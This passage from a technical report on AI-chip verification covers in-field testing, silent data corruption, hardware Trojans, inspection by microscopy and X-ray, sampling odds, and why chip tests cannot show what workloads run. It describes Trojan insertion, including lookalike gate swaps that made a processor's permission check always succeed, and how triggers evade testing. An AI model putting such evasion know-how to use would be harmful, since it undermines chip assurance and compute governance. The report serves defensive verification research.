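Operators can also repeat scan tests in the data centre. The chip needs circuits that fetch test inputs and expected results from storage, such as adjacent flash memory, and use them to test one part of the chip at a time. Mitra and colleagues cite a design that increased the chip's area and power consumption by 1% each, and slowed programs by 3% when tests ran alongside them. Intel, Amazon and NVIDIA have put versions of this method into products.

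In Intel's version, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan*, the owner downloads a file of tests for the exact version of the processor. Software then halts all other work on one core for up to 200 milliseconds while it runs the tests, and reports "pass", "fail" or "untested". Testing 64 cores one after another would take up to 13 seconds per file, but the other cores could keep working. Harith, Mahadevan and colleagues (2025), in *In-field testing using In-system deterministic ATPG patterns (IS-EDT)*, discuss a similar approach for AI chips, in which one part is tested while the rest stays in use.

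The manufacturer can add new tests as it learns about new defects, and a data centre has time to run them. But the chips have already passed the factory's scan tests, so repeating those tests will mostly catch chips that have deteriorated since. Mitra and colleagues argue that finding defects that the factory tests missed will take better test patterns and a better choice of voltage and clock speed.

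Test conditions are also harder to control outside the factory. The chip has to adjust voltage and clock speed with its own circuits, temperature is difficult to set, and activity elsewhere on the chip can affect the result. As in the factory, a chip with a design bug will pass. The owner also depends on the manufacturer for the tests and has little way to judge how thorough they are.

#### Checking the program's own results

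Another approach is to check the calculations that customers actually need. Matrix multiplication allows a cheap check, as in this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the answer adds up to 41. The GPU can also get this total by adding up each row of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and then calculating 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If a defect had changed the 22 to 23, the two totals would differ. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

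Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. Lei and colleagues reduced this effect by adding up the results before the matrix unit rounded them from 32 bits to 16. When the totals still differed by a suspicious amount, the software repeated part of the calculation to check for an error.

They also used calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, so the two versions can be compared with little extra work. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of the matrix multiplications. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the program it didn't cover.

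Repetition works because most of these defects cause errors only some of the time. A GPU that made the same mistake in both calculations would pass, just as the Pentium's faulty divider would have. ByteDance therefore also replays training steps on different GPUs and compares the results.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 1,000 accelerators in every million corrupt data silently, as Google's estimate suggests, and a buyer runs a diagnostic that catches 30% of them. About 700 per million of the accelerators that pass will still be defective. If the diagnostic catches 70%, about 300 per million will be. Passing therefore reduces the chance that a chip is defective by a factor of only about 1.4 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

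Extra testing is less useful for finding the rarest errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 million replays, an engineer would need to run about 300 million replays. At one second per replay, the test would take nine and a half years, and the GPU might deteriorate during that time.

A pass can also go out of date quickly. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that diagnostics had flagged for a memory fault, and it then passed every test. A month later it was corrupting data again, and the diagnostics reported the same fault.

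The risk of a silent error also depends heavily on the size of the job. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and makes a silent error every 45 days, a randomly chosen accelerator has about a one-in-a-million chance of making one in an hour of work. Somebody using a single GPU for an afternoon can usually ignore that risk. A 54-day training run on 16,000 GPUs takes about 21 million GPU-hours, so its operator should expect around 19 errors unless the defective GPUs are removed first. The real number could be higher, because this calculation uses Google's median error rate and some defective chips fail far more often.

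A chip therefore follows its instruction set only with some probability. The chance of a defect depends on the individual chip and its age, and the chance that the defect causes an error depends on the voltage, the temperature and the program. A certificate issued when the chip is new can't account for all of these. One of the four GPUs that ByteDance tested in six number formats failed only in 64-bit arithmetic. It might work well for a company that trains language models in 16-bit arithmetic but give wrong answers to a weather forecaster who needs 64-bit.

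## Whether the chip does anything beyond its specification

All the tests described so far begin with something the chip is supposed to do and check that it does it. In January 2013, semiconductor and software experts met in Virginia to discuss what this leaves out. The report of their workshop, CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, says the industry works hard to confirm that a chip performs as intended but pays little attention to a second question: "Does it do anything else?" (CCC and SRC are the Computing Community Consortium and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, two American research organisations.)

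Extra functions are harder to test for because nobody has a list of them. A specification describes what a chip should do and usually doesn't mention what it shouldn't. CCC and SRC add that early design documents are often deliberately vague about security, to avoid restricting the designers too soon.

### Instructions that appear in no manual

Many processors respond to instructions that their public manuals don't list. Manufacturers include some of these for testing and debugging. Others exist by accident, because the circuit that decodes instructions responds to bit patterns that nobody assigned a meaning to.

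In 2017 the security researcher Christopher Domas released a tool that searches for undocumented instructions, and it found some in x86 processors from several manufacturers. In 2018 he showed that an obscure instruction on some of VIA's C3 processors, from the early 2000s, could give an ordinary program complete control of the computer.

The same kind of search on a GPU can cover every operation code but not every instruction. On NVIDIA's Turing generation, 12 bits of each instruction name the operation, which gives only 4,096 codes to try. The whole instruction has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10^38 patterns, and trying them all at 10^12 patterns a second would take about 10^19 years. In practice, testers have to assume that if the chip ignores part of an instruction for a few values, it ignores that part for every value. They would therefore miss a hidden function that needed one particular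 untested value there.

Finding an undocumented instruction also doesn't show why it is there. The manufacturer can check the hardware description to see what the decoder does with any bit pattern, but an outsider can only run the instruction and watch for effects, some of which may not be visible to software.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan's hidden function might shut the chip down, leak a secret key or let a program read protected memory. Some Trojans are always active, while others activate only on a trigger, such as a particular number arriving in a register. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues trace public discussion of the threat to the US Department of Defense in 2005.

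An attacker outside the chip company may have the best opportunity when the company sends its finished layout to the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files could replace a few logic gates with others from the same library, and the foundry would print the altered design as usual. They think no practical defence would exist if the whole foundry were malicious and could change anything.

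A Trojan could also enter earlier, through an employee of the chip company or a circuit block bought from another supplier. CCC and SRC considered this more likely than an attack during fabrication, because getting into design files is easier than getting into a factory. They thought accidental bugs were more likely than either to cause security problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, treats compromise of the supply chain as the more serious threat from hostile states, because a single alteration could spread to an entire production run.

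### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

In the small circuit from the explanation of scan tests, an OR gate sends its result to cell D. If somebody added circuitry that flips D whenever a 64-bit register elsewhere on the chip holds one secret number, the four scan tests would still pass unless they happened to load that number into the register. The test software works out the tests from the netlist, which doesn't include the added circuitry, so it wouldn't create a test specifically for that number.

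Random testing doesn't help much either. A 64-bit register can hold about 1.8 × 10^19 different values. A tester who tried a billion random values a second for a year would try about 3.2 × 10^16 and have a 0.17% chance of hitting the secret one. The test would have to run for about 1,750 years to have a 95% chance.

If every copy of the chip has the same Trojan, a tester can share the work among them. A thousand chips running for a year would have an 82% chance of hitting the trigger. But an attacker can lengthen the trigger much more easily than the tester can add chips. A 128-bit trigger might need only a few hundred more transistors, and a million chips running for a year would have about a 1 in 10^16 chance of hitting it. The tester would also have to notice when the Trojan became active, which could be difficult if it only leaked a few bits of a key.

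The usual statistical bounds from random tests are no use here, because an attacker can choose an input that the tests will almost certainly never include.

Formal proof can do better, because it covers every input, and it doesn't always need a full specification. CCC and SRC describe how software researchers prove narrower security properties, such as that secret data entering a program at one point never reaches a public output, and they suggest doing the same for hardware. On a chip, an engineer might try to prove that no signal at the network connection ever depends on the secret key, except through the encryption circuit. A Trojan in the hardware description that leaked the key to that connection would make the proof fail. The proof would not cover leaks through other routes, or circuitry that somebody added after the engineer had finished.

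### Power and timing fingerprints

A Trojan has physical effects even before it is triggered. Its transistors leak a little current, and connecting a new gate to an existing wire slightly slows the signals on that wire. Engineers can look for these effects without harming the chip.

To look for hardware Trojans, engineers first measure the power use and signal delays of several chips under a fixed set of inputs, then take those chips apart and check that the circuits match the design. If they do, the measurements become a fingerprint of a good chip, and the engineers can compare other copies with it. Without taking chips apart, they could only find copies that differ from the rest, and a Trojan in every copy would become part of the fingerprint.

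The main difficulty is that good chips vary. On an accelerator with 50 billion transistors, a Trojan of 1,000 transistors would add about 0.000002% to the transistor count. Makers of burn-in equipment have found that chips of the same design from the same wafer can differ by up to 30% in idle power. Testers can improve their chances of detecting a Trojan by measuring small regions of the chip, keeping the rest as quiet as possible and averaging many readings. They can also measure delays by raising the clock speed until a signal arrives too late, but this checks only the paths that the test uses, and ordinary variation between transistors may hide the effect of one extra gate.

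Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing, including power measurements, because it is cheap compared with physical inspection. They expect it to provide only limited assurance, but they did not try it on their own Trojans. Those Trojans replace existing gates, so they would change the chip's power use even less than Trojans that add gates.

### Comparing the circuit with its layout

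Inspection can find a Trojan without triggering it, because the extra or altered gates must be somewhere on the chip. Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on four real chips made with progressively finer manufacturing processes, from 90 to 28 nanometres (nm).

The researchers split into two teams. The red team made ten changes for each chip, and the blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. Since nobody can add gates to a finished chip, the red team altered copies of the design files instead, as innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. If the red team replaced a logic gate in the file with filler, for example, the real chip appeared to have an extra gate.

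The gates are in the chip's lowest layer. To photograph them, the blue team ground away most of the silicon from the back, dissolved the rest with a chemical and put the chip under a scanning electron microscope. Software joined thousands of pictures and lined them up with the design file. It then checked for logic gates where the file showed only filler, and compared each remaining gate with a reference picture of its type.

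| Process | Gates and other cells on the chip | Added gates found | Replaced gates found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye in a reasonable time. Dirt caused many of them, and on the 28 nm chip a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of gates. The researchers expected a cleaner room and a better microscope to improve the results.

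Checking an AI accelerator this way would take far more work. The blue team took 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph a die of eight square centimetres. Microscopes designed for this work are faster, and a laboratory could use several. But leading accelerators have much smaller features than a 28 nm chip, so the pictures would need more detail. If an accelerator had a billion gates and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, somebody would have to check about 245,000 false alarms.

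The method also checks only the gates, so it could miss a Trojan made by rerouting wires in the layers above. Finding one would require photographing and removing those layers one at a time.

### Gates that look alike

The three misses on the 28 nm chip could have come from poor pictures or from gates that look the same even in good ones. A better microscope would solve only the first problem. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published pictures to find out which problem caused the misses.

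They reduced each type of gate to the positions of its vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures. To remove noise, they lined up 50 examples of each type and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of gate types with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of dots that lined up. One pair of OR gates had 16 dots between them, of which 12 lined up, for a score of 0.75.

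The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.50 at 28 nm. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had a perfect score of 1, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the close matches had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

This is good evidence that some of the problem is in the gates, since averaging 50 pictures should remove most of the noise. The prediction that finer processes will be worse is less well supported, because it rests on one library at 28 nm and accelerators use processes several generations newer.

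The new method found all 24 of the red team's replaced gates, including the three the original study missed. It reduced false alarms for replaced gates from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but at 65 nm they rose from six to more than 5,000 because the method misclassified bright specks in the images as vias.

That perfect result depended on the red team's choices. A real attacker would look for replacement gates that most closely matched the originals, but the red team had not. To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor core. In the 28 nm version, swapping inverters and buffers in two places made the processor's permission check always succeed, so any program could read protected memory. They did not manufacture the chip, but their existing images of each gate indicated that the swaps would be invisible.

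Ordinary testing might still have caught this Trojan. An inverter in place of a buffer gives the wrong output for every input, so a scan test based on the original netlist would probably fail, provided the attacker didn't also control the test. Trying to read protected memory without permission would expose it too. A Trojan activated only by a rare trigger could pass those tests, but it would need many more altered gates, and each would have to go unnoticed under the microscope. Inspection and testing are therefore more useful together than alone.

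Defending against lookalike gates adds little to a chip's area or power use. When the researchers barred the design software from using any of the nine gate types in the five identical pairs, the processor's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred gates, but it would look different from the gate it replaced.

Some Trojans change what a transistor does without changing the shape of a gate. An attacker who controlled part of the manufacturing process could do this by altering the doping, the small amounts of other elements that make silicon conduct in a particular way. Special electron-microscope methods can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole die.

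### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a chip, so they can show its inner layers while the outer ones stay in place. The sharpest method is ptychography, in which a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots and a computer works out the structure from how the X-rays scatter. Fattaruso reports in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that until recently the method's resolution was about 15 nm, too coarse for the smallest transistors.

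The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how researchers in 2024 imaged a commercial chip from a 7 nm process at a resolution of 4 nm. They used the Swiss Light Source, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which Fattaruso says could in theory be cut to one hour.

The equipment that made that picture recorded about 14,000 points a second, so in 40 hours it could cover a cube only about five micrometres wide. Covering an eight-square-centimetre die to the same depth would take more than 140,000 years at that speed, or about 3,600 years at the speed possible in theory.

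This kind of imaging also usually requires cutting out a small piece of the chip, because the X-rays must pass through the sample from many sides and a whole chip is too wide for the beam to cross edge to edge. A variant called laminography avoids the cut by tilting the flat chip relative to the beam. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) describes how researchers rotated a chip with the beam at 61 degrees to the perpendicular to build a three-dimensional image they could compare with the design. Anthony Levi, one of the researchers, suggested that the method might one day help certify chips before they are installed. At the time, the team still had to improve the method's speed and resolution.

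A chip that X-ray imaging leaves intact might still stop working, because a strong dose of X-rays can damage transistors. For now, X-ray imaging is most useful for closely examining a small area that someone already suspects.

### What to compare the pictures with

A perfect picture of a chip is useful only if the inspector knows what the chip should contain. The inspector could compare several copies and look for one that differs. But Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, points out that all the copies could have the same Trojan.

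The inspector therefore needs both the layout and evidence that it matches a hardware description that people have examined. Otherwise, a Trojan that the chip company itself put in the design would appear in both the picture and the layout, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Chip companies usually can't publish their layouts even if they want to, because a layout reveals the foundry's confidential library of gates. One of the researchers in the German study had designed the chips it examined, but the team could still release only altered, anonymous versions of the layouts. When Flashbots wrote its essay, 130 nm was the most advanced process with a public library. An inspector of an AI accelerator would need both the designer and the foundry to grant private access.

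Inspection also can't detect a stolen key. Many chips contain a secret key that they use to sign statements about themselves. If somebody in the factory writes that key into the chip and keeps a copy, the chip still matches its design exactly, but the person with the copy can imitate the chip. Flashbots favours designs that generate the key inside the chip, from electrical noise or tiny variations between transistors, so that nobody in the factory needs to know it.

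### How many chips to destroy

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, because they know of no other way to image its tens of billions of transistors. They aren't sure that even destructive imaging can cover the whole chip. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking dozens apart cannot guarantee that the others are free of Trojans.

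The X-ray results don't overturn this, because 4 nm resolution is of little help if imaging a whole die takes thousands of years. The German study of destructive imaging is mildly encouraging, since it covered 1.5 million cells at 28 nm in a day and a half. But it covered only one layer, over about 1/800 of the area of an accelerator die.

Inspectors don't necessarily need a guarantee about every chip, however. They could choose some at random, destroy them and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose they take 300 chips from a shipment of 100,000, and that their inspection never misses an alteration:

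| Altered chips in the shipment | Chance that the 300 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 80 (about one wafer) | 21% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

If just one chip is altered, the inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Even destroying the sample of 300 would cost $6 million at $20,000 per chip, and photographing those chips at the speed of the German study would take one microscope about 1,000 years.

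Real inspections also miss some alterations. If each inspection of an altered chip had only a 50% chance of finding the alteration, the 95% in the first row would fall to 78%. Inspecting about 600 chips would bring it back to 95%. But inspecting more chips helps only if the misses are random. If the attacker has swapped two gates that look identical, every inspection will miss the swap, however many chips the inspectors destroy.

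How serious this is depends on how many chips the attacker needs to modify. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection could be a real obstacle to an attacker who needs to modify many, such as a state trying to hide a large training run from treaty inspectors. It is nearly useless against an attacker who needs to modify only one. For example, chips in a cluster may share unencrypted data because they are all assumed to be trustworthy, so a single altered chip could expose the whole group's data.

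Inspecting one chip is enough to find an alteration present in every copy, provided the inspectors have a trustworthy layout to compare it with and their method can detect the change. If somebody adds a Trojan to the design files before the foundry makes its masks, for example, every chip printed from those masks will contain it. Altering just one chip in 100,000 would be harder to catch by sampling, but it would also be harder for the attacker, who would probably have to edit a finished chip by hand or swap it for another on its way to the customer. Records of who handled each chip may be a better defence against that than inspection under a microscope.

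### Checking chips while they are being made

If inspecting finished chips can't provide enough assurance, the alternative is to watch how they are made. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine possible attacks at each stage from design to fabrication, and the available defences. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and argue for several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral organisations would carry out the verification, using methods that let companies share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

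This supports the earlier Oxford report but does not independently confirm it, because Harack is an author of both. The case for layering methods is still convincing, because each one described above has a different weakness. Electrical tests can miss a Trojan with a rare trigger, while imaging can miss a gate that looks like another, and neither can detect a copied key.

Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for spending a limited budget. They would start by protecting the layout files: strictly limiting who can open them, logging every edit, and adding digital signatures that reveal any change on the way to the foundry. They would also remove lookalike gates early, because a company has to do this only once for each library. Routine electrical tests are the next cheapest step, and electron microscopy is for products that justify the cost.

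Designers can also try to make a layout harder to tamper with, for example by leaving an attacker less empty space for extra gates. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* tested this kind of defence in a competition on 7 nm layouts. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to remove weaknesses from the layouts, while three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the best-defended layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The 7 nm process is much closer to those used for AI accelerators than the processes in the imaging studies were. However, the competition used only design files, so it doesn't show whether a foundry or an inspector would have noticed the Trojans.

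Governments have begun to write such measures into guidance. Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, reports that the US National Security Agency and a group of defence laboratories released two documents on 25 August 2026. One lists threats to custom chips during design and manufacture, and the other sets out practices for the first of three planned levels of assurance.

Verifying production would require more cooperation than most chip companies now offer, because trade secrets are at stake. Harack and colleagues suggest that if two rival states both had to trust a chip, they might need to design and build it together.

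*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a more modest aim, modelled on the inspection of nuclear sites. A state could still tamper with its own chips, but it would risk leaving evidence that inspectors could find later, in a cross-section of a chip or a mismatch in a register of chips. This aim fits the sampling figures better than a demand for certainty does. An inspection with a 21% chance of discovering tampering proves little about a shipment, but it might deter a government with a lot to lose from being caught.

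Another option is to use simpler chips for the parts that matter most. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, so a device that monitors an accelerator might be verifiable even if the accelerator isn't. Larger features make chips slower and more expensive, though. Flashbots estimates that a chip made in a 130 nm process can cost 20 times as much as the same chip made in a 28 nm process, and be 5 to 10 times worse in speed or power use. That might be acceptable for a small monitoring chip, but not for the accelerator itself.

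## Why a correct chip does not reveal which workloads it runs

Even if an inspector knew for certain that an accelerator had no design bugs, defects or hidden circuitry, they still wouldn't know what the owner uses it for, and further tests of the chip wouldn't help.

### What a test result is about

A chip test supports the claim that the chip returns the result its specification requires when it runs program P on input x. A perfect test would establish this for every program and input. A rule about AI depends on a different kind of claim, for example that the owner ran program P on input x between March and June.

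Two data centres could have identical, perfect chips, with one forecasting the weather and the other training a language model. Every possible chip test would give the same results in both, so an inspector with all the results couldn't tell which was which. The results can't show the owner's choice of P and x, because the owner makes it after the test and can change it at any time. Testing chips in service doesn't reveal that choice either. Meta's Ripple runs alongside customers' programs, but it only checks the answers to its own tests.

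Proof that a chip is correct makes it slightly harder for an inspector to rule out a forbidden program, because a chip that perfectly implements a general-purpose instruction set will run any program written for that instruction set, including the forbidden one.

Harack and colleagues consider this the central difficulty in verifying agreements that regulate AI. A state needs a credible way to show which rules its computations follow, and other states can't reliably find out the details without its cooperation.

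### One matrix multiplication, three uses

Here is a small calculation of the kind that matrix units perform:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\end{pmatrix}$$

The chip works out 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22.

This could be part of a scientific simulation. Suppose an ecologist starts with one brown insect and two green ones. Each brown insect leaves 5 brown and 6 green offspring, and each green one leaves 7 brown and 8 green. The next generation has 19 brown insects and 22 green ones.

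In a language model, the 1 and 2 could represent a piece of text, and the 5, 6, 7 and 8 would be weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Running a trained model, known as inference, consists largely of multiplications like this one.

Training starts with the same multiplication, in what engineers call the forward pass. Suppose the output should have been 20 and 20. The errors are then −1 and 2, and the backward pass uses another matrix multiplication to work out how to correct each weight:

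$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The software subtracts a small fraction of this result from the weights. If the fraction is a tenth, the weights become 5.1, 5.8, 7.2 and 7.6. The same input now gives 19.5 and 21, which is closer to the target.

A model with many layers needs one more multiplication per layer, to pass the errors back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore has two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) likewise estimate in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

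A tester who ran the first multiplication would learn that the chip correctly returns 19 and 22. That result is equally useful to the ecologist, a chatbot company and a laboratory training a new model.

Real accelerators do all of these jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments on nine models of NVIDIA GPU included training, inference, physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a single NVIDIA H200 to train and run 17 language models and to run 25 workloads unrelated to AI, one of which was idling.

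### What differs between the uses

Each use combines these operations differently. Inference repeats the forward pass with fixed weights. Training adds a backward pass and then updates the weights at every step. A simulation may apply one matrix thousands of times and often needs 64-bit numbers, while 16 bits or fewer are usually enough for AI programs.

Memory traffic also differs between training and generating text. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 NVL can perform 835 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.9 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. It therefore has to perform about 214 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. When a model generates text for one user, the chip reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte,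 so the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time. Training usually processes many pieces of text at once, so the chip uses each weight it reads many times.

Large training jobs also need a lot of communication between chips. The chips typically process different pieces of text, then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this communication often limits the speed of large-scale training. In inference, separate groups of chips can answer different users without exchanging anything.

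These differences arise while the program is running, so a chip test before or after the job would record none of them. Some show up in the electric current that a GPU draws, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses to check an operator's claims.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers gain more from running extra computation at inference time and from adapting existing models.

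### 10^26 operations in 116 days

From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company has 25,000 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is just under half the H100 NVL's 16-bit peak:

25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

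Testing can confirm each chip's speed. Together with a count of the chips, this shows that the company could perform 10^26 operations in 116 days. It doesn't show that the company did so, or why.

The company might have trained one model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That assumes six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. It might instead have trained two models with half as much computation each, neither of which it would have had to report. At the same speed, it could have used an existing trillion-weight model to process 50 trillion tokens. It could also have simulated the climate, or left the chips switched off. Even if an inspector knew that the company had trained a model, the operation count wouldn't show whether the model was for designing medicines or writing malicious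 software.

Capacity is better evidence of what the company did not do. Even at their peak 16-bit speed, 25,000 H100 NVLs would need 55 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a company that had owned them for only a month couldn't have reached the threshold by using them for 16-bit training. A company with 1,000 chips would need 3.8 years. The inspector has to base this calculation on the fastest number format that would work for training, though, and many chips are at least twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

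In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using this kind of reasoning to exclude data centres too small for a large training run. They warn, however, that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train one model together. Five such sites would have the 25,000 chips in the example. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training spread over many sites will be almost as efficient as training at one. In that case, an inspector who counts the chips at one site can rule out very little without also knowing about the others.

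### Building the limit into the hardware

Testing could still provide some evidence about use if manufacturers made chips that were unable to do the forbidden work. They could leave out instructions, cap the chip's speed or restrict its links to other chips.

#### Leaving out circuits

NVIDIA has already drastically reduced some chip functions for commercial reasons. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists the B200's speed in 64-bit arithmetic as 37 trillion operations a second and that of its successor, the B300, as 1.2 trillion. By these figures, the B300 might look nearly useless for simulations that need 64-bit numbers.

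But programmers can build 64-bit arithmetic out of the low-precision operations that AI uses. Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, do it with 4-bit numbers. In the format they use, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Doubling them gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, which can serve as digits in base 13 if negative digits are also allowed. For example, 100 is 8 × 13 − 4, and 50 is 4 × 13 − 2. Multiplying them takes four small products:

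100 × 50 = (8 × 4) × 169 − (8 × 2) × 13 − (4 × 4) × 13 + (4 × 2) = 5,000

Some 8-bit numbers need three 4-bit digits, so nine 4-bit matrix multiplications can exactly replace any 8-bit one. Replacing a 64-bit matrix multiplication takes 75 of them and a more elaborate method based on remainders. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation GPU, this method was up to 8.2 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic.

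Such substitutes don't always save time. The method of Uchino and colleagues uses at least 36 multiplications of 8-bit matrices to replace one multiplication of 64-bit matrices. On the B200, which has much faster 64-bit circuits than the workstation GPU, the method ran at 0.1 to 0.7 times the chip's native speed for fairly small result matrices and 0.7 to 1.9 times for large ones.

A test of the workstation GPU's 64-bit instructions would correctly measure 1.85 trillion operations a second, but the chip can do the equivalent of 15 trillion in large matrix multiplications by using other instructions. Testing can confirm that an instruction is capped, but the cap limits the calculation only until somebody finds a faster way to do it without that instruction.

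A manufacturer who wanted to prevent AI training would remove the matrix units instead. Programs could still multiply matrices with ordinary arithmetic, but much more slowly. The B200's listed speed is 75 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, a thirtieth of its 2,250 trillion in 16-bit. If the 25,000 chips in the earlier example slowed down by that factor, their 116-day job would take nine and a half years. That would stop most developers, although one with enough money could buy 30 times as many chips. Removing the units would also stop the chips' legitimate AI work, so it makes more sense for gaming hardware than for data centres. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) shows how policymakers could specify gaming chips whose design limits their AI performance.

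#### Capping speed

A lower speed also makes training more expensive without ruling it out. If each of the 25,000 chips ran at a tenth of its speed, the company would need either 250,000 chips to finish in the same time or just over three years with the original number. Gupta (2024) notes that the Chinese company Tencent trained a language model on NVIDIA's H20, a chip that complied with US export limits at the time. Designers can also improve the features that a rule does not limit. Ning and Wentzlaff found designs within the US limits that generated text 27% faster than a restricted chip they used for comparison.

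Other limits could apply only when needed. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA A100 and restricted its L2 cache, a memory that all the processor's cores share. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size cut a language model's prompt-processing speed by up to 80% but hardly affected how fast it generated a reply. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed reply generation instead. Lowering clock speeds affected workloads more generally.

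These limits can affect programs differently depending on how they use memory, which is more selective than slowing the whole chip. But the programs in these tests were matrix multiplications, and a cache handles a matrix of weights the same way as a matrix of data on insect offspring. A simulation with the same pattern of memory use would presumably slow down too.

#### Restricting links between chips

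Scher and Thiergart consider limits on communication especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text for inference, but not the corrections that chips exchange in a large training run.

Sending weight corrections during training takes far more data than sending tokens. A link that carries four million bytes a second can handle a million four-byte tokens a second. The same link would take nearly six days to send one full set of corrections for a trillion weights, at two bytes each, and a training run needs many thousands of steps.

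The owner could compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Each group could also train smaller models on its own. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 128 chips would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in 116 days, roughly 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold. Testing the chips wouldn't be enough to confirm the limit, because somebody would also have to check the cables and make sure nobody added more.

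### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

NVIDIA has tried to restrict one use of a chip while keeping it fast for everything else. In February 2021 it announced that its upcoming RTX 3060 graphics card would mine cryptocurrency more slowly, so that more cards would go to gamers, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). The card's limiter cut mining speed by nearly half when it detected a specific mining workload, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke*. NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent users from removing the limiter.

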